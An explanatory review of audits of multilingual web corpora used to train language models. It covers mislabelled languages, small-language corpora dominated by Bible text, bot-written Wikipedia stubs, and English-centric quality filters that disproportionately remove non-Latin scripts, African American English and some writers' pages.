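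Signoroni and Rychlý also looked at which varieties of Lombard had survived. Lombard has no agreed spelling, and writers use several systems that roughly correspond to their regions. A classifier assigned 13% of the Lombard in Glot500 and 3% of that in HPLT 3.0 to eastern systems. The share in CulturaX was 98%, but those are the station stubs. Real text in eastern varieties is almost absent from all four corpora. The audit can't establish why. Eastern speakers may write less online, or the identifier may recognise their spelling less often, and only the second would be a filtering error.

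### What HPLT's own inspection found

In *HPLT 3.0*, Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) also audited samples of their corpus, and their results look far better. They had native or fluent speakers read between 50 and 1,000 documents in each of 23 languages, with an average of 348 per language. They report the share of documents in the wrong language as a 95% range.

| | Documents in the wrong language |
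|---|---|
| Bosnian | 66–75% |
| Asturian | 19–31% |
| Croatian | 6–12% |
| Yorùbá | 4–11% |
| Each of the other 19 | At most 6% |

The other 19 include English, Chinese, Hindi and Slovak. Most of the Bosnian errors were again Serbian in Latin script, and the Asturian corpus often contained Spanish.

The good results and the Lombard result describe the same dataset. Oepen and colleagues inspected the languages for which they could find readers, and most of those are national languages with a lot of text. HPLT 3.0 covers nearly 200 combinations of language and script, so the inspection leaves most of them unread, including those where errors are likeliest. (MADLAD-400's developers, by contrast, audited their small languages before release.)

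By the time the readers reported the problem, Oepen and colleagues had already trained one family of models on the Asturian, Bosnian and Croatian corpora. They left the three languages out of the next family.

Readers agreed much less about quality than about language. One of the two readers of the Czech sample marked 34% of the documents as unnatural, and the other marked 1%. An audit's estimate of how much text is in the wrong language is therefore fairly reliable, but its estimate of low-quality text depends heavily on who read the sample.

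### FineWeb2's checks by native speakers

For FineWeb2, Penedo and colleagues asked native speakers to read 2,000 random documents labelled as each of three languages: Gilaki (spoken on Iran's Caspian coast), Bavarian and Moroccan Arabic. The readers judged only whether each document was in the language. The samples were taken before the word-list filter was applied, so the judgements could also be used to measure its effect. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

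| | Gilaki | Bavarian | Moroccan Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the language, out of 2,000 | 42 | 1,389 | 35 |
| Precision before the filter | 2.1% | 69.5% | 1.8% |
| Documents the filter kept | 147 | 1,431 | 749 |
| Of those, in the language | 40 | 1,358 | 31 |
| Precision after the filter | 27.2% | 94.9% | 4.1% |
| Recall of the filter | 95.2% | 97.8% | 88.6% |

The filter worked well for Bavarian. For Gilaki it removed 95% of the wrong documents and only two good ones, but there were so many wrong documents to begin with that those left still outnumber the good ones by almost three to one. For Moroccan Arabic it let more than 700 wrong documents through. Penedo and colleagues attribute this to the identifier's training data, which represents Moroccan Arabic poorly.

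A user who downloads the Moroccan Arabic corpus should therefore expect about one document in 24 to be in Moroccan Arabic. This is striking because the pipeline's developers took more care over small languages than most. However, three languages can't represent more than 1,000, and Gilaki had one of the highest contamination scores.

The recall figures for Gilaki and Moroccan Arabic are based on 42 and 35 documents, respectively, so the true values could be as low as about 84% and 74%. As in CommonLID, the figures also leave out text that the identifier missed.

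### An agent reads the Slovak web

Reading 100 lines can miss a problem that affects one page in 50, and nobody can read all 26.5 million documents in FineWeb2's Slovak corpus. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) gave part of the work to an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 5, which could count and search across the whole corpus but read at most 300 documents per run. The agent was not told which kinds of defect to look for. Whenever it suspected one, it had to write a search rule that selected the affected documents. A native speaker then judged a sample of each rule's selections, mixed with documents from other sources, without knowing where each document came from.

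Three runs, costing $2.21 to $2.84 each, produced seven rules. A document counted as defective if it was in another language, mixed Slovak with Czech, or was junk.

| What the rule selected | Share of the corpus | Defective, out of those judged |
|---|---|---|
| Content farm on two free hosting services | 5.32% | 14 of 19 |
| Pornographic spam (three overlapping rules) | 0.20–0.39% | 10 of 12 to 20 of 20 |
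| Pages that three other identifiers call Czech | 0.17% | 17 of 21 |
| A second rule for Czech pages | 0.12% | 9 of 17 |
| Suspected machine translations | 0.28% | 1 of 14 |
| Random documents, for comparison | – | 2 of 25 |

The content farm consists of 1,408,437 machine-generated documents. They are long, so they make up 12.3% of all the words in the corpus, and at their peak they supplied 38.7% of the Slovak documents from one 2023 crawl. They passed every filter, with a mean language score of 0.98 and no near-duplicates in the corpus. Most of the pages are in something like Slovak, so a better language identifier would not remove them.

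Czech text was a much smaller problem. The broader of the two rules selected 44,251 documents, many of them from Slovak shops that copy product descriptions from Czech catalogues. This count is a minimum because the rule requires all three identifiers to agree. That many mislabelled pages would overwhelm a corpus the size of Gilaki's, but Slovak has five million speakers and enough text online to keep the Czech pages a small part of its corpus.

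Deleting everything the rule selects would remove some genuine Slovak along with the catalogues. In a pilot run, the agent noticed that all three identifiers also tend to label informal Slovak as Czech when the writer leaves out the accents.

The random sample had a defect rate of 8%, but it contained only 25 documents, so the true rate could be from 2% to 25%. One person made all the judgements, labelling 255 of the 358 documents drawn, and received a clearer definition of junk partway through. The shares of the corpus, by contrast, come from exact counts of what each rule selects.

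The agent was not especially good at finding problems. When Šuppa and colleagues showed the same model the 300 documents with the lowest language scores, it proposed four rules that the speaker's labels supported, more than any run of the agent. This cost $1.03. The agent did add the count for the whole corpus. Rules from either method can be reused to check the next release without another reader, and all seven run on 26.5 million documents in 0.7 seconds. Someone who knows the language still has to confirm each rule first, because suspected problems can turn out to be acceptable text. The speaker judged 14 of the suspected machine translations and found 13 acceptable.

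### What a reader of the corpus never sees

All these audits sample text that the filters kept, so they measure precision, and therefore how much of the kept text isn't in the labelled language. Pages that the identifier assigned to another language, or that fell below a threshold, can't appear in the sample, however large it is.

Judging corpora by precision alone can even favour one that has lost most of its usable text. Kreutzer and colleagues audited Sundanese, a major language of Java, in both OSCAR and mC4. They found that 99% of OSCAR's Sundanese corpus was usable, compared with 60% of mC4's. But OSCAR had only 676 lines and mC4 had 280,719 sentences, so OSCAR had roughly 670 usable lines and mC4 had roughly 167,000 usable sentences. Much of this gap arises because OSCAR draws on a single crawl and mC4 draws on 71.

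Somali is a more extreme case, since none of the 42 lines in OSCAR's Somali corpus was in Somali. The absence of Somali text is a more serious fault than the 42 polluted lines an audit would record, which would not harm any model. Somali text did exist on the web. ParaCrawl's developers found 14,879 English–Somali pairs on the sites they selected, and 81% of a sample were usable.

Reading discarded pages at random would not solve this, because if one page in a million is in Wolof, a reader would have to go through about 100 million pages to find 100. Publishing intermediate versions of a corpus partly helps. Penedo and colleagues released FineWeb2 as it stood before the quality rules and word lists, so anyone can check what those steps removed from the Wolof corpus. But that version had already been through language identification, so mislabelled Wolof pages are still scattered among other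 languages. To count those, researchers would have to start from pages they already know to be in Wolof, such as the archives of a Wolof news site, and trace what happened to each one.

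## What the surviving text in small languages is about

A corpus entirely in Wolof can still misrepresent the people who write Wolof, since it might consist of one translated book. Checking for this requires recording where the text came from and what it is about, as well as its language. MADLAD-400 does this for every language in its corpus.

### Twenty documents per language

Kudugunta and colleagues audited corpora in 498 languages. Two of them divided up the languages, partly by which scripts they could read, and looked at 20 documents in each. They didn't speak most of the languages, so they sometimes searched the web for clues, as Kreutzer and colleagues' volunteers had. They kept noisy corpora but dropped any that was mostly noise or had 20 documents or fewer. This removed 79 languages and left 419.

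Twenty documents are enough to recognize a corpus with a single source. If all 20 are scripture, scripture probably makes up at least 86% of the corpus.

Among the dropped corpora, the one for Serer, another language of Senegal, was English boilerplate, and the one for Arabic in Latin letters contained no correct text. Other corpora contained usable text but were mislabelled. Text labelled Chokwe, a language of Angola, was in the language of Kiribati, a Pacific island state. Text labelled Fang was in Bulu, a related language of Cameroon. The researchers renamed these corpora or merged them into the right ones.

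The Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI) hosts the corpus and publishes the auditors' notes on every language. For 131 of the 419 languages, the auditors gave the source, without qualification, as the Bible or other text from Jehovah's Witnesses or the Latter-day Saints. They described the text in another eight as mostly of this kind, which brings the total to about a third of the languages. The count is approximate because some notes are only a word or two long.

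All 139 corpora that are wholly or mainly religious text have fewer than 8,000 documents. About 280 of the kept languages have fewer than 10,000 documents, and these corpora make up roughly half of them. The table shows how much the sources vary.

| Language | Documents | What the auditors found |
|---|---|---|
| Wolof | 871 | Mostly Bible |
| Acehnese (Indonesia) | 966 | Bible |
| Balinese (Indonesia) | 637 | Bible |
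| Dzongkha (Bhutan) | 1,899 | Mainly Buddhist text, possibly in Tibetan |
| Tongan | 4,612 | News, Bible and government text |
| Tulu (India) | 632 | Mostly Wikipedia |
| Santali in Latin script (India) | 183 | All from local news |
| Basaa (Cameroon) | 216 | Some blog posts |

The Santali corpus is smaller than most of the biblical ones, so a small corpus doesn't have to be scripture. A few local news sites can supply enough other text.

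Most of the Telugu and Tamil text typed in Latin letters was pornographic, as were about half of the 26,723 Hindi documents typed that way. The auditors thought the Telugu and Tamil text was good as language, and an audit that checked only the language would have passed all three corpora. The developers' general list of suspect strings covers pornography only in English and Chinese. For Chinese they added a much longer list, which cut the Chinese corpus's file size by 56%. They kept the Hindi, Telugu and Tamil corpora with a note about the content.

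FineWeb2 has an even larger share of religious corpora than MADLAD-400. Penedo and colleagues listed the most common websites in its smaller corpora and identified 39 Bible-related sites and four belonging to Wikipedia or its sister projects. In 1,320 of the 1,868 corpora (70%), these sites supplied more than half the documents, and most of that was Bible content. The method misses scripture on less common sites, but it counts everything on jw.org, including magazine articles published there by the Jehovah's Witnesses. FineWeb2's share is higher partly because it includes many very small corpora, with about a third containing 100 documents or fewer.

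### The scripture loop

Scripture can reach a corpus because it is the text the identifier recognizes best. To train an identifier, developers need text whose language is certain. For *GlotLID*, Kargaran, Imani and colleagues (2023) generally avoided web crawls because their labels are unreliable, and used Wikipedia, news sites, storybooks and religious texts instead. In the version of this data that Foroutan and colleagues used, 1,254 of 1,938 languages (65%) had only Bible text, and all but 172 had at least some.

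As a result, "the classifier conflates domain with language", according to *No Language Left Behind* (2022), the paper on the NLLB translation project. Suppose a model was trained only on scripture in Wolof but on news and sport in French. It will give a Wolof post about football, full of club names and borrowed words, a lower score for Wolof than it gives a Wolof psalm.

Foroutan and colleagues measured this effect by training a language identifier only on Bible text and testing it on other kinds of text. The table gives its F1 scores, in percent.

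| Test text | Languages with at least 10,000 training sentences | Languages with fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Bible | 99.6 | 98.8 |
| Universal Declaration of Human Rights | 88.5 | 79.6 |
| Stories and books | 85.2 | 76.4 |
| News and Wikipedia | 80.0 | 75.1 |
| Chat logs, web text and translation data | 59.3 | 64.3 |

The identifier did fairly well on formal prose and badly on the text most like the open web. The gap between 99 and about 60 is too wide to dismiss, even though each row covers a different set of languages and wrong labels may explain some of the low scores in the last collection. Their contrastive training method raised the bottom row by about one point at most. More varied training text seems to help more. In their main experiment, languages with several kinds of training text did better on the Declaration, but having more text did not reliably help.

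Later filters can favor scripture too. For languages without a Wikipedia, Penedo and colleagues set several of FineWeb2's quality thresholds using GlotLID's training text. A page in such a language is therefore more likely to pass if its lines and punctuation resemble those of a Bible translation. MADLAD-400 removes documents with many flagged sentences, and it flags any sentence whose language label differs from the document's. A post that switches between Wolof and French could easily fail this test, while a translated gospel probably would not.

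A new identifier trained on the filtered text can inherit the old one's bias toward scripture. Kudugunta and colleagues trained one this way for MADLAD-400. They added crawled text that had already passed Caswell and colleagues' filters to its training data, hoping to make it more reliable on web pages. This may have worked, because even a little news or conversation adds variety. But where the crawled text was mostly scripture, the new identifier would have learned to favor scripture too.

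GlotLID only partly fits this pattern, because its developers mostly avoided crawled text. Its bias comes directly from the Bible translations. None of these studies compares successive identifiers, so they don't show whether the bias grows with each round or just persists.

Tests of language identifiers can have the same bias. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that using existing identifiers to choose CommonLID's pages tilted the test towards the genres those identifiers were trained on.

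### Articles that nobody wrote

Wikipedia, the other main source for small languages, also has quality problems. In *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024) cleaned every edition except the English one as if it were ordinary web text. They deleted characters outside each language's usual scripts and removed identical or nearly identical articles. This removed 29% of all articles but only 12% of the characters, since most of the removed articles were short.

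Bots, which are programs that generate articles from a template and a database, wrote many of these. Tatariya and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that bots wrote 99% of the articles in Cebuano, a major language of the Philippines. Removing near-duplicates cut the Cebuano edition's 6.1 million articles by 80%. Across all editions, a larger share of bot-written articles was correlated with a smaller share of text kept (−0.56).

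People also leave placeholder articles. The check for identical text removed almost 60% of the Yorùbá edition's 33,819 articles, and many of the removed articles consisted of a single word meaning "Reference". In Dagbani, 48 articles about different places in northern Ghana contained the same sentence, which gives only the district and region.

Machine translation is harder to find. The Assamese article on Alexander Fleming was mostly a copy of the English one, which the researchers could detect because Assamese and English use different scripts. The same check can't find English in a Yorùbá article, since both languages use the Latin script. The researchers tried a language identifier instead, but it removed too much genuine text in some creoles and pidgins, including Nigerian Pidgin.

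Some small Wikipedia editions are of good quality. Tatariya and colleagues sorted the editions into four tiers by how much text survived filtering, and 113 of those in the languages with the fewest resources reached the top tier. The researchers think dedicated volunteer moderators are the reason.

One experiment tested whether the removed text was worthless by training a small model on each of 50 editions, before and after cleaning, and having it sort texts by topic. Most scores changed by less than five points. The Cebuano model improved by 12%, but the Acehnese model lost 12 points after cleaning removed more than half of its 13,000 articles. When a larger, already trained model was adapted to Acehnese, the cleaned text worked better. Repetitive articles may therefore help a model that has almost nothing else to learn from.

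On the wider web, evidence of machine translation is mostly anecdotal. MADLAD-400's auditors suspected it in Esperanto, Corsican, Meadow Mari (a language of Russia) and Klingon (invented for *Star Trek*). They acknowledge that people can't reliably detect machine-generated text in a language they don't speak, so there may be much more of it, like the content farm in FineWeb2's Slovak corpus.

### Why so little else survives

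A corpus may be mostly scripture because people publish little else online in the language, because the crawl missed what else they publish, or because the filters kept scripture at a higher rate than other text. Penedo and colleagues blame both the shortage of online text and the narrow range of data used to train language identifiers, but they don't estimate how much each contributes.

A simple calculation shows how strong the filters' preference would have to be. Suppose scripture makes up a share $s$ of a language's crawled pages, and the filters keep a fraction $r_s$ of scripture pages and $r_o$ of other pages. If $s'$ is scripture's share of the finished corpus, then

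$$\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \frac{s}{1-s} \cdot \frac{r_s}{r_o}$$

If half the crawled pages are scripture and the filters keep it twice as often as other text, the corpus will be 67% scripture. For the corpus to reach 95%, the filters would have to keep scripture 19 times as often. But if 90% of the crawled pages were scripture, keeping it about twice as often would be enough to reach 95%.

Foroutan and colleagues' F1 scores suggest that, on average, language identification alone keeps scripture at less than twice the rate of other text. This estimate is rough because the formula needs recall, not F1. The preference for scripture could be much stronger in some languages, and later filters may add to it. But it probably can't explain hundreds of almost wholly biblical corpora unless most of the crawled text in those languages was already scripture.

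Researchers can't tell from a finished corpus whether the missing text was never published or never crawled. To find out, they need an independent list of websites in the language. For Somali, ParaCrawl's developers had selected such a list of sites, which showed that usable text existed. For many other languages, much everyday writing is in private messages and closed groups, which a public crawl doesn't collect.

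MADLAD-400 also comes in a version without quality filtering, which makes a partial test of the filters possible. That version has about 36,400 documents labelled Wolof, of which only 871 survived filtering. Wolof speakers could read a sample of the removed documents. If they found many posts about ordinary life, that would suggest the filters changed what the corpus is about, whereas mostly French or junk would suggest they worked as intended. The test would still miss Wolof pages that were labelled as another language.

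### What this text can reveal about a community

A Bible translation is good evidence of how to write grammatical sentences in a language, but weak evidence of what the language's speakers value today, because its content comes from an ancient text that is largely the same in every language. Two communities could disagree about marriage, authority or the treatment of strangers, and their translations of the same chapter would barely differ in content.

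The religion in this text may not be the community's own. Nearly all Wolof and Acehnese speakers are Muslim, and most Balinese are Hindu, yet the auditors found mainly or only Bible text in all three corpora. That text reflects the work of translators and publishers much more than the beliefs of most speakers. An encyclopedia stub that gives a region's population and area contains almost nothing about how people there think they should live.

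Scripture is still useful for learning a language. *OpenBibleTTS* (2026) reports how well speech systems trained on Bible recordings read other kinds of text. In low-resource languages, listeners rated one of these systems above Google's Gemini, although Gemini did better across all the languages tested. The test used only 20 utterances across ten languages, and it measured speech quality, which doesn't bear directly on norms.

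Religious text also matters deeply to many of these communities, so removing it would create a different distortion. Tonga's constitution declares the Sabbath sacred, and Buddhism is central to public life in Bhutan. A Tongan corpus without Christianity or a Dzongkha corpus without Buddhism would leave out a major source of people's values. But a corpus that consists only of scripture doesn't show how people interpret it, which parts they emphasize or where they disagree with it. Sermons, letters to newspapers and family arguments would be better evidence of that.

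## Whose writing quality filters remove

Text that gets the right language label can still fail the quality filters that follow. Developers wrote many of the filters' rules for English pages, and some of these rules reject almost all text in Thai, Chinese or Hindi. Researchers can also study whose English pages the filters remove, because dialects, addresses and "about" pages reveal something about the writers.

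### Rules that assume English

Besides its rules on final punctuation and page length, C4 drops lines of fewer than three words and any page that contains a banned word (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021, *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*). Many later pipelines, including FineWeb's, borrow rules that DeepMind wrote for its Gopher model. These require a page to have at least 50 words, an average word length of 3 to 10 characters, and at least two of eight common English words, such as "the" and "with".

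The table shows how the word rules apply to "Yesterday we bought fish and vegetables at the market" in four languages. Lengths are in Unicode characters and exclude the final punctuation mark.

| | Sentence | Words if split at spaces | Average length | Actual words | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Yesterday we bought fish and vegetables at the market. | 9 | 5.0 | 9 | 5.0 |
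| Hindi | कल हमने बाजार से मछली और सब्जियां खरीदीं। | 8 | 4.1 | 8 | 4.1 |
| Thai | เมื่อวานเราซื้อปลาและผักที่ตลาด | 1 | 31 | 8 | 3.9 |
| Chinese | 昨天我们在市场买了鱼和蔬菜。 | 1 | 13 | 9 | 1.4 |

C4's punctuation rule keeps only lines that end in a full stop, an exclamation mark, a question mark or a closing quotation mark. Hindi sentences usually end in । and Chinese sentences in 。, so the rule drops lines that end in either mark. Adding the two marks to the list would save those lines, but it wouldn't help Thai, which normally has no mark at the end of a sentence.

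A program that finds words by looking for spaces counts a whole Thai or Chinese sentence as one word. The line fails the three-word minimum, and a Chinese article of 20 unbroken paragraphs has about 20 "words", far below the minimum of 50. Each long "word" also exceeds the maximum average length. Splitting the text correctly solves this for Thai, but the Chinese sentence still fails because its real words are shorter than the three-character minimum.

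A banned-word filter that compares whole words, split at spaces, misses banned words inside a line of Thai, which is written without spaces between words. A filter that searches for the banned characters anywhere also flags harmless words. The Chinese character 性 can mean "sex", but it also ends ordinary nouns such as 可能性 ("possibility") and 重要性 ("importance").

MADLAD-400's developers ran into several of these problems. One of their rules flags any sentence of fewer than 20 characters. The English sentence above has 54 characters with its full stop, while the Chinese one has 14 and would be flagged as suspiciously short. More seriously, the program measured length by splitting text at spaces. According to the notes that Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI) publishes with the corpus, this affected 14 languages, including Thai, Burmese, Japanese, Cantonese and Shan. The developers noticed the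 fault and kept everything, so for 13 of these languages the "clean" corpus is the same as the "noisy" one, and it retains bad text instead of losing good text. Only the Chinese versions differ, because Chinese had a separate filter for pornography.

Some of MADLAD-400's other rules match English phrases. Before sorting pages by language, the developers discarded every page that contained "privacy policy", "terms of use" or "use cookies". A Yorùbá blog built on an English website template could lose a page because of a notice in the footer, while a page with the same notice in Yorùbá would pass.

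### How FineWeb2 adapts the rules

For FineWeb2, Penedo and colleagues first chose a suitable tool to split each language's text into words. Open-source tools exist for Thai, Khmer, Lao, Tibetan and Burmese, among others. For a language without its own tool, they used one made for a related language, such as the Italian tool for Sicilian.

The researchers also replaced the eight English words, using every word above a certain frequency rather than a fixed number, because languages differ in how many words they use for the same function. German, for example, uses *der*, *die* and *das* where English has only "the".

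Choosing the numerical limits was harder. The researchers compared five methods:

- Keep the English limit.
- Choose the limit that removes the same share of text in the new language as the English limit removes in English.
- Choose the limit that removes the worst 10% of a reference text.
- Multiply the English limit by the ratio of the two languages' medians.
- Put the limit the same number of standard deviations from the mean as in English.

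If $\mu$ is the mean, $\sigma$ the standard deviation and $t$ the limit, the last method gives language $L$ the limit

$$t_L = \mu_L + \frac{t_{\text{English}} - \mu_{\text{English}}}{\sigma_{\text{English}}} \cdot \sigma_L$$

Adapting the minimum by the second method could keep the Chinese sentence in the corpus. Suppose the English minimum of three characters per word removes 1% of English Wikipedia. The Chinese minimum is then whatever value removes 1% of Chinese Wikipedia. If that value is 1.3, the sentence passes because its average is 1.4.

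Penedo and colleagues trained 207 small models to compare the methods in nine languages. They did not train a model for any method that would have removed more than 75% of the documents in some language, or none of them. The English limits failed this test for two of the three groups of rules.

| Group of rules | English limits | Best method | Reference text | Documents removed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
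| Line endings and line length | Unusable | Worst 10% | Wikipedia | 40% |
| Page length, word length and symbols | Unusable | Same share as in English | Wikipedia | 47% |
| Repetition | Worse than every adapted method tested | Same distance from the mean | Common Crawl | 26% |

The adapted rules raised test scores in all nine languages. They still favour encyclopedic writing, because two of the three groups of rules take their limits from Wikipedia wherever a language has one. A limit that removes the worst 10% of Wikipedia articles on each measure removes far more of the web. Much of that is junk, but chat transcripts and poems also differ from encyclopedia articles in their line endings and line lengths.

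Some limits, including the 50-word minimum, are the same for every language. Greenlandic often packs into one word what English spreads over several, so a Greenlandic post needs more content to pass. Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that corpora designed for a single language, often by native speakers, sometimes produce better models than their own corpus does.

### What C4's word list removed

These problems concern whole languages. To find out which speakers within a language lose text, researchers need information about the writers, and most of the evidence comes from English.

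Dodge and colleagues compared two versions of C4, with and without the banned-word rule. The list of banned words was originally meant to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions. It contains slurs, but also words such as "sex".

| | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Without the word list | 395 million | 198 billion |
| With the word list | 365 million | 156 billion |

The list removed about 8% of documents but 21% of the text. The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for those that remained. The most likely reason is that a single banned word removes a whole document, and a long document has more chances to contain one.

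To compare dialects, Dodge and colleagues used a classifier that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets. It had learned from US census data which words are typical of tweets from places with different racial and ethnic populations. It describes the language of a text, not the race of its author.

| Most likely dialect | Documents removed by the word list |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
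| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

After filtering, only 0.07% of C4's documents were labelled African American English, and 97.8% were labelled White-aligned.

Part of the difference may come from the classifier, because some words on the list, including a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed, may themselves lead it to label a text African American English. Texts with that label would then be more likely to contain a banned word than other texts in the same dialect. The removals would still be harmful, since people do write those words without meaning to offend, but the 42% may not apply to African American English that contains none of them.

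The researchers also checked which identities the removed documents mention. They used pointwise mutual information, which here amounts to

$$\log \frac{P(\text{removed} \mid \text{document mentions the identity})}{P(\text{removed})}$$

A score of zero would mean that mentioning the identity makes no difference to whether the list removes a document. Mentions of sexual orientation had the highest scores, above those of racial and ethnic identities. In a small sample that the researchers read, 22% of the documents mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual, so they were not the kind of text the list was designed to remove. Several were about same-sex relationships, including marriage.

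A larger sample gave similar results. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 removed documents into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. Some documents in those groups may still have been offensive, so 31% is not an estimate of how many removals were justified.

Some newer pipelines avoid this rule. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a filter that checks web addresses against a list of 4.6 million blocked domains and scores the words in each address. FineWeb2's developers took a similar approach. An address filter won't delete a medical article because of one word in its text, but it can remove every page of a wrongly listed site.

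### School newspapers and GPT-3's filter

OpenAI used a classifier to choose web pages for GPT-3. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt it from the published description. They trained it to distinguish Wikipedia, books and web pages that were popular on Reddit from a random sample of Common Crawl. It scores each page from 0 to 1 by how closely the page resembles the first set.

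Gururangan and colleagues applied the copy to 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. School newspapers are a useful test because they cover similar subjects everywhere and a school's address can be linked to census data. The researchers then estimated how each characteristic related to a school's average score, holding the others constant.

| Change in the school or its area | Change in average score, in percentage points |
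|---|---|
| From a wholly rural to a wholly urban county | +6.9 |
| 10 points more adults with a degree | +0.6 |
| Home values twice as high | +1.0 |
| Twice as many students | +0.6 |
| Public instead of private | +1.5 |

Each effect is modest, but they add up. The model predicts an average score of about 0.36 for a hypothetical public school with 2,000 students in a wholly urban county, in an area where 60% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000. It predicts about 0.22 for one with 250 students in a wholly rural county, in an area where 20% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $100,000. Both schools have 16 students per teacher.

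GPT-3's developers did not use a fixed cut-off. They kept pages at random, with a probability that rose steeply with the score $s$:

$$P(\text{kept}) = (2 - s)^{-9}$$

An article scoring 0.36 would have a 1.2% chance of surviving, roughly double the 0.6% chance for one scoring 0.22. These figures are only a rough guide, because articles from the same school vary widely.

Wealth and scores are only weakly linked, since the characteristics together explain only 14% of the variation among schools. A simple preference for privilege also wouldn't explain why public schools score higher. The sample includes only schools that used one company's website template, so it probably leaves out many of the poorest schools and some of the richest.

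An article's subject can affect its score more than the school's location. In a separate analysis of 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, while doubling the length raised it by 9. The comparison of schools did not control for subject, so urban schools' advantage could come partly from what their students chose to write about.

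The classifier's scores also had little to do with other ideas of quality. It gave similar scores to articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets. On 12,100 English exam essays by foreign learners, its scores correlated only weakly with the examiners' marks (0.12), and the exam question predicted its scores much better than the marks did. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate scored far higher than essays on whether group travel is best, and the travel essays tended to describe personal experiences. Prize-winning plays and poetry scored below fan fiction.

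### Websites whose owners describe themselves

School newspapers are a narrow genre, but *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) covers 10.3 million English-language websites that have an "about" page. The researchers used programs to extract from each "about" page where the owner was based, what the site was about and, for individuals, what roles they claimed. They then ran one other page from each site through ten filters, six for quality and four for English.

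Most of the filters score pages, so the researchers compared them by removing roughly the lowest-scoring 10%. A group that lost 20% of its pages therefore lost them at about twice the average rate. The table shows results for three classifiers trained on different examples of good writing. The last column shows which groups did best when only the top 10% of pages were kept.

| Examples of good writing | Roles that lost most when the bottom 10% went | Roles that kept most when only the top 10% stayed |
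|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and Reddit links (as for GPT-3) | Home inspectors 33%, realtors 24% | Correspondents 38%, game developers 37% |
| Reddit links | Home inspectors 31%, residential property specialists 27% | Game developers 43%, game designers 39% |
| Wikipedia | Wedding planners 21%, home inspectors 20% | Laureates 35%, sopranos 33% |

The results of quality filtering closely reflect the examples of good writing that developers choose. Reddit users share a lot of writing about software and games, and Wikipedia has many articles about music. A developer who picks examples therefore also picks subjects and the people who write about them. The quality models gave lower scores to pages by people in less prestigious occupations, but the relationship was small.

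Gopher's rules removed about 28% of all pages, but 42% of those by jewellery designers, 38% of those by illustrators and only 16% of those by counsellors. The researchers read pages from some of the subjects that lost the most, such as fashion and online shops. Many were lists of product names, probably from sites that relied on pictures. Removing such a page does little harm to a language model, even if the artist is excellent.

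The filters for English showed the clearest regional differences. CLD2 was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page linked to Eastern Asia as one linked to Northern Europe. Many of the East Asian sites belonged to companies selling equipment, a subject that scores poorly everywhere. But Asian sites still scored lower for English than sites from any other continent when the researchers controlled for subject and page length.

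Lucy and colleagues found two reasons why English filters removed pages containing English. Language identifiers misclassified English text as another language when it contained many names of local people, places or products. Other pages mixed languages, such as English with Chinese in Eastern Asia or with Polish in Eastern Europe. Filters usually score the whole document, so a Polish paragraph can cause the filter to remove the English paragraphs around it.

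Two results suggest that filters don't simply favour the powerful. A country's economic output had no significant relationship with its pages' scores. The filters also tended to prefer pages by individuals to pages by organisations. Gopher's rules, for instance, removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations' pages. The researchers had expected the opposite, since organisations can pay for editing, but organisations' pages were shorter and more repetitive.

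The regional effects may be larger in practice. The researchers included only pages that fastText had given an English score above 0.5, so English text that scored lower never entered the study. They also ran each filter alone, whereas real pipelines apply several in a row. The effects could also be smaller, because the programs that read the "about" pages identified the right country for about 91% of the sites they labelled.

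### African American English in twelve corpora

The word list that Dodge and colleagues studied belongs to one corpus from 2019. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 open corpora for African American English, which they call African American Language. Many, but not all, African Americans use this variety, which has its own grammar. For example, "He be driving" means he drives regularly. The researchers used the same classifier as Dodge and colleagues and counted the documents for which African American English was the most likely label.

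| Corpus | Documents labelled African American English |
|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| C4 without the word list | 0.11% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| RefinedWeb | 0.12% |
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18% |

RedPajama-v2, which has had relatively little filtering, has the highest share, though its figure comes from a sample and could be off by half. FineWeb-Edu, the subset of FineWeb that a classifier chose for educational value, has the lowest. Its share is about 30 times lower than FineWeb's, and the two can be compared directly because one is a subset of the other.

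The classifier often mislabels texts as African American English. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers of the variety, all trained in linguistics or computational linguistics, to judge texts from C4. The speakers found features of the variety in 45% of the texts given a probability between 0.5 and 0.6 but in only 23% of those above 0.9, so the classifier was least reliable at the highest probabilities. Many of the texts they rejected were lists of search terms or of artists' names, such as Lil Wayne. When each probability range is weighted by its number of documents, about 42% of the texts above 0.5 contained the variety.

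The annotators thought a native speaker was unlikely to have written 51% of the texts that did contain African American English. Most of these looked machine-made, and others included companies' social media posts that imitated Black slang. At least 12% of the C4 documents labeled as African American English shared passages with hip hop lyrics. One text that resembled African American English was in Hawaiian Creole. Training on C4 therefore exposes a model to even less everyday African American English than the 0.07% suggests, and to some imitations of it.

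Deas and colleagues also tested 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity and quality. They used texts from RedPajama-v2 that the classifier had labelled African American or White-aligned English with a probability of at least 0.8. Thirteen of the 16 filters gave the African American English texts lower scores on average, and so were more likely to remove them. At least two of the exceptions were trained with Wikipedia as an example of good writing, although Wikipedia contains little African American English.

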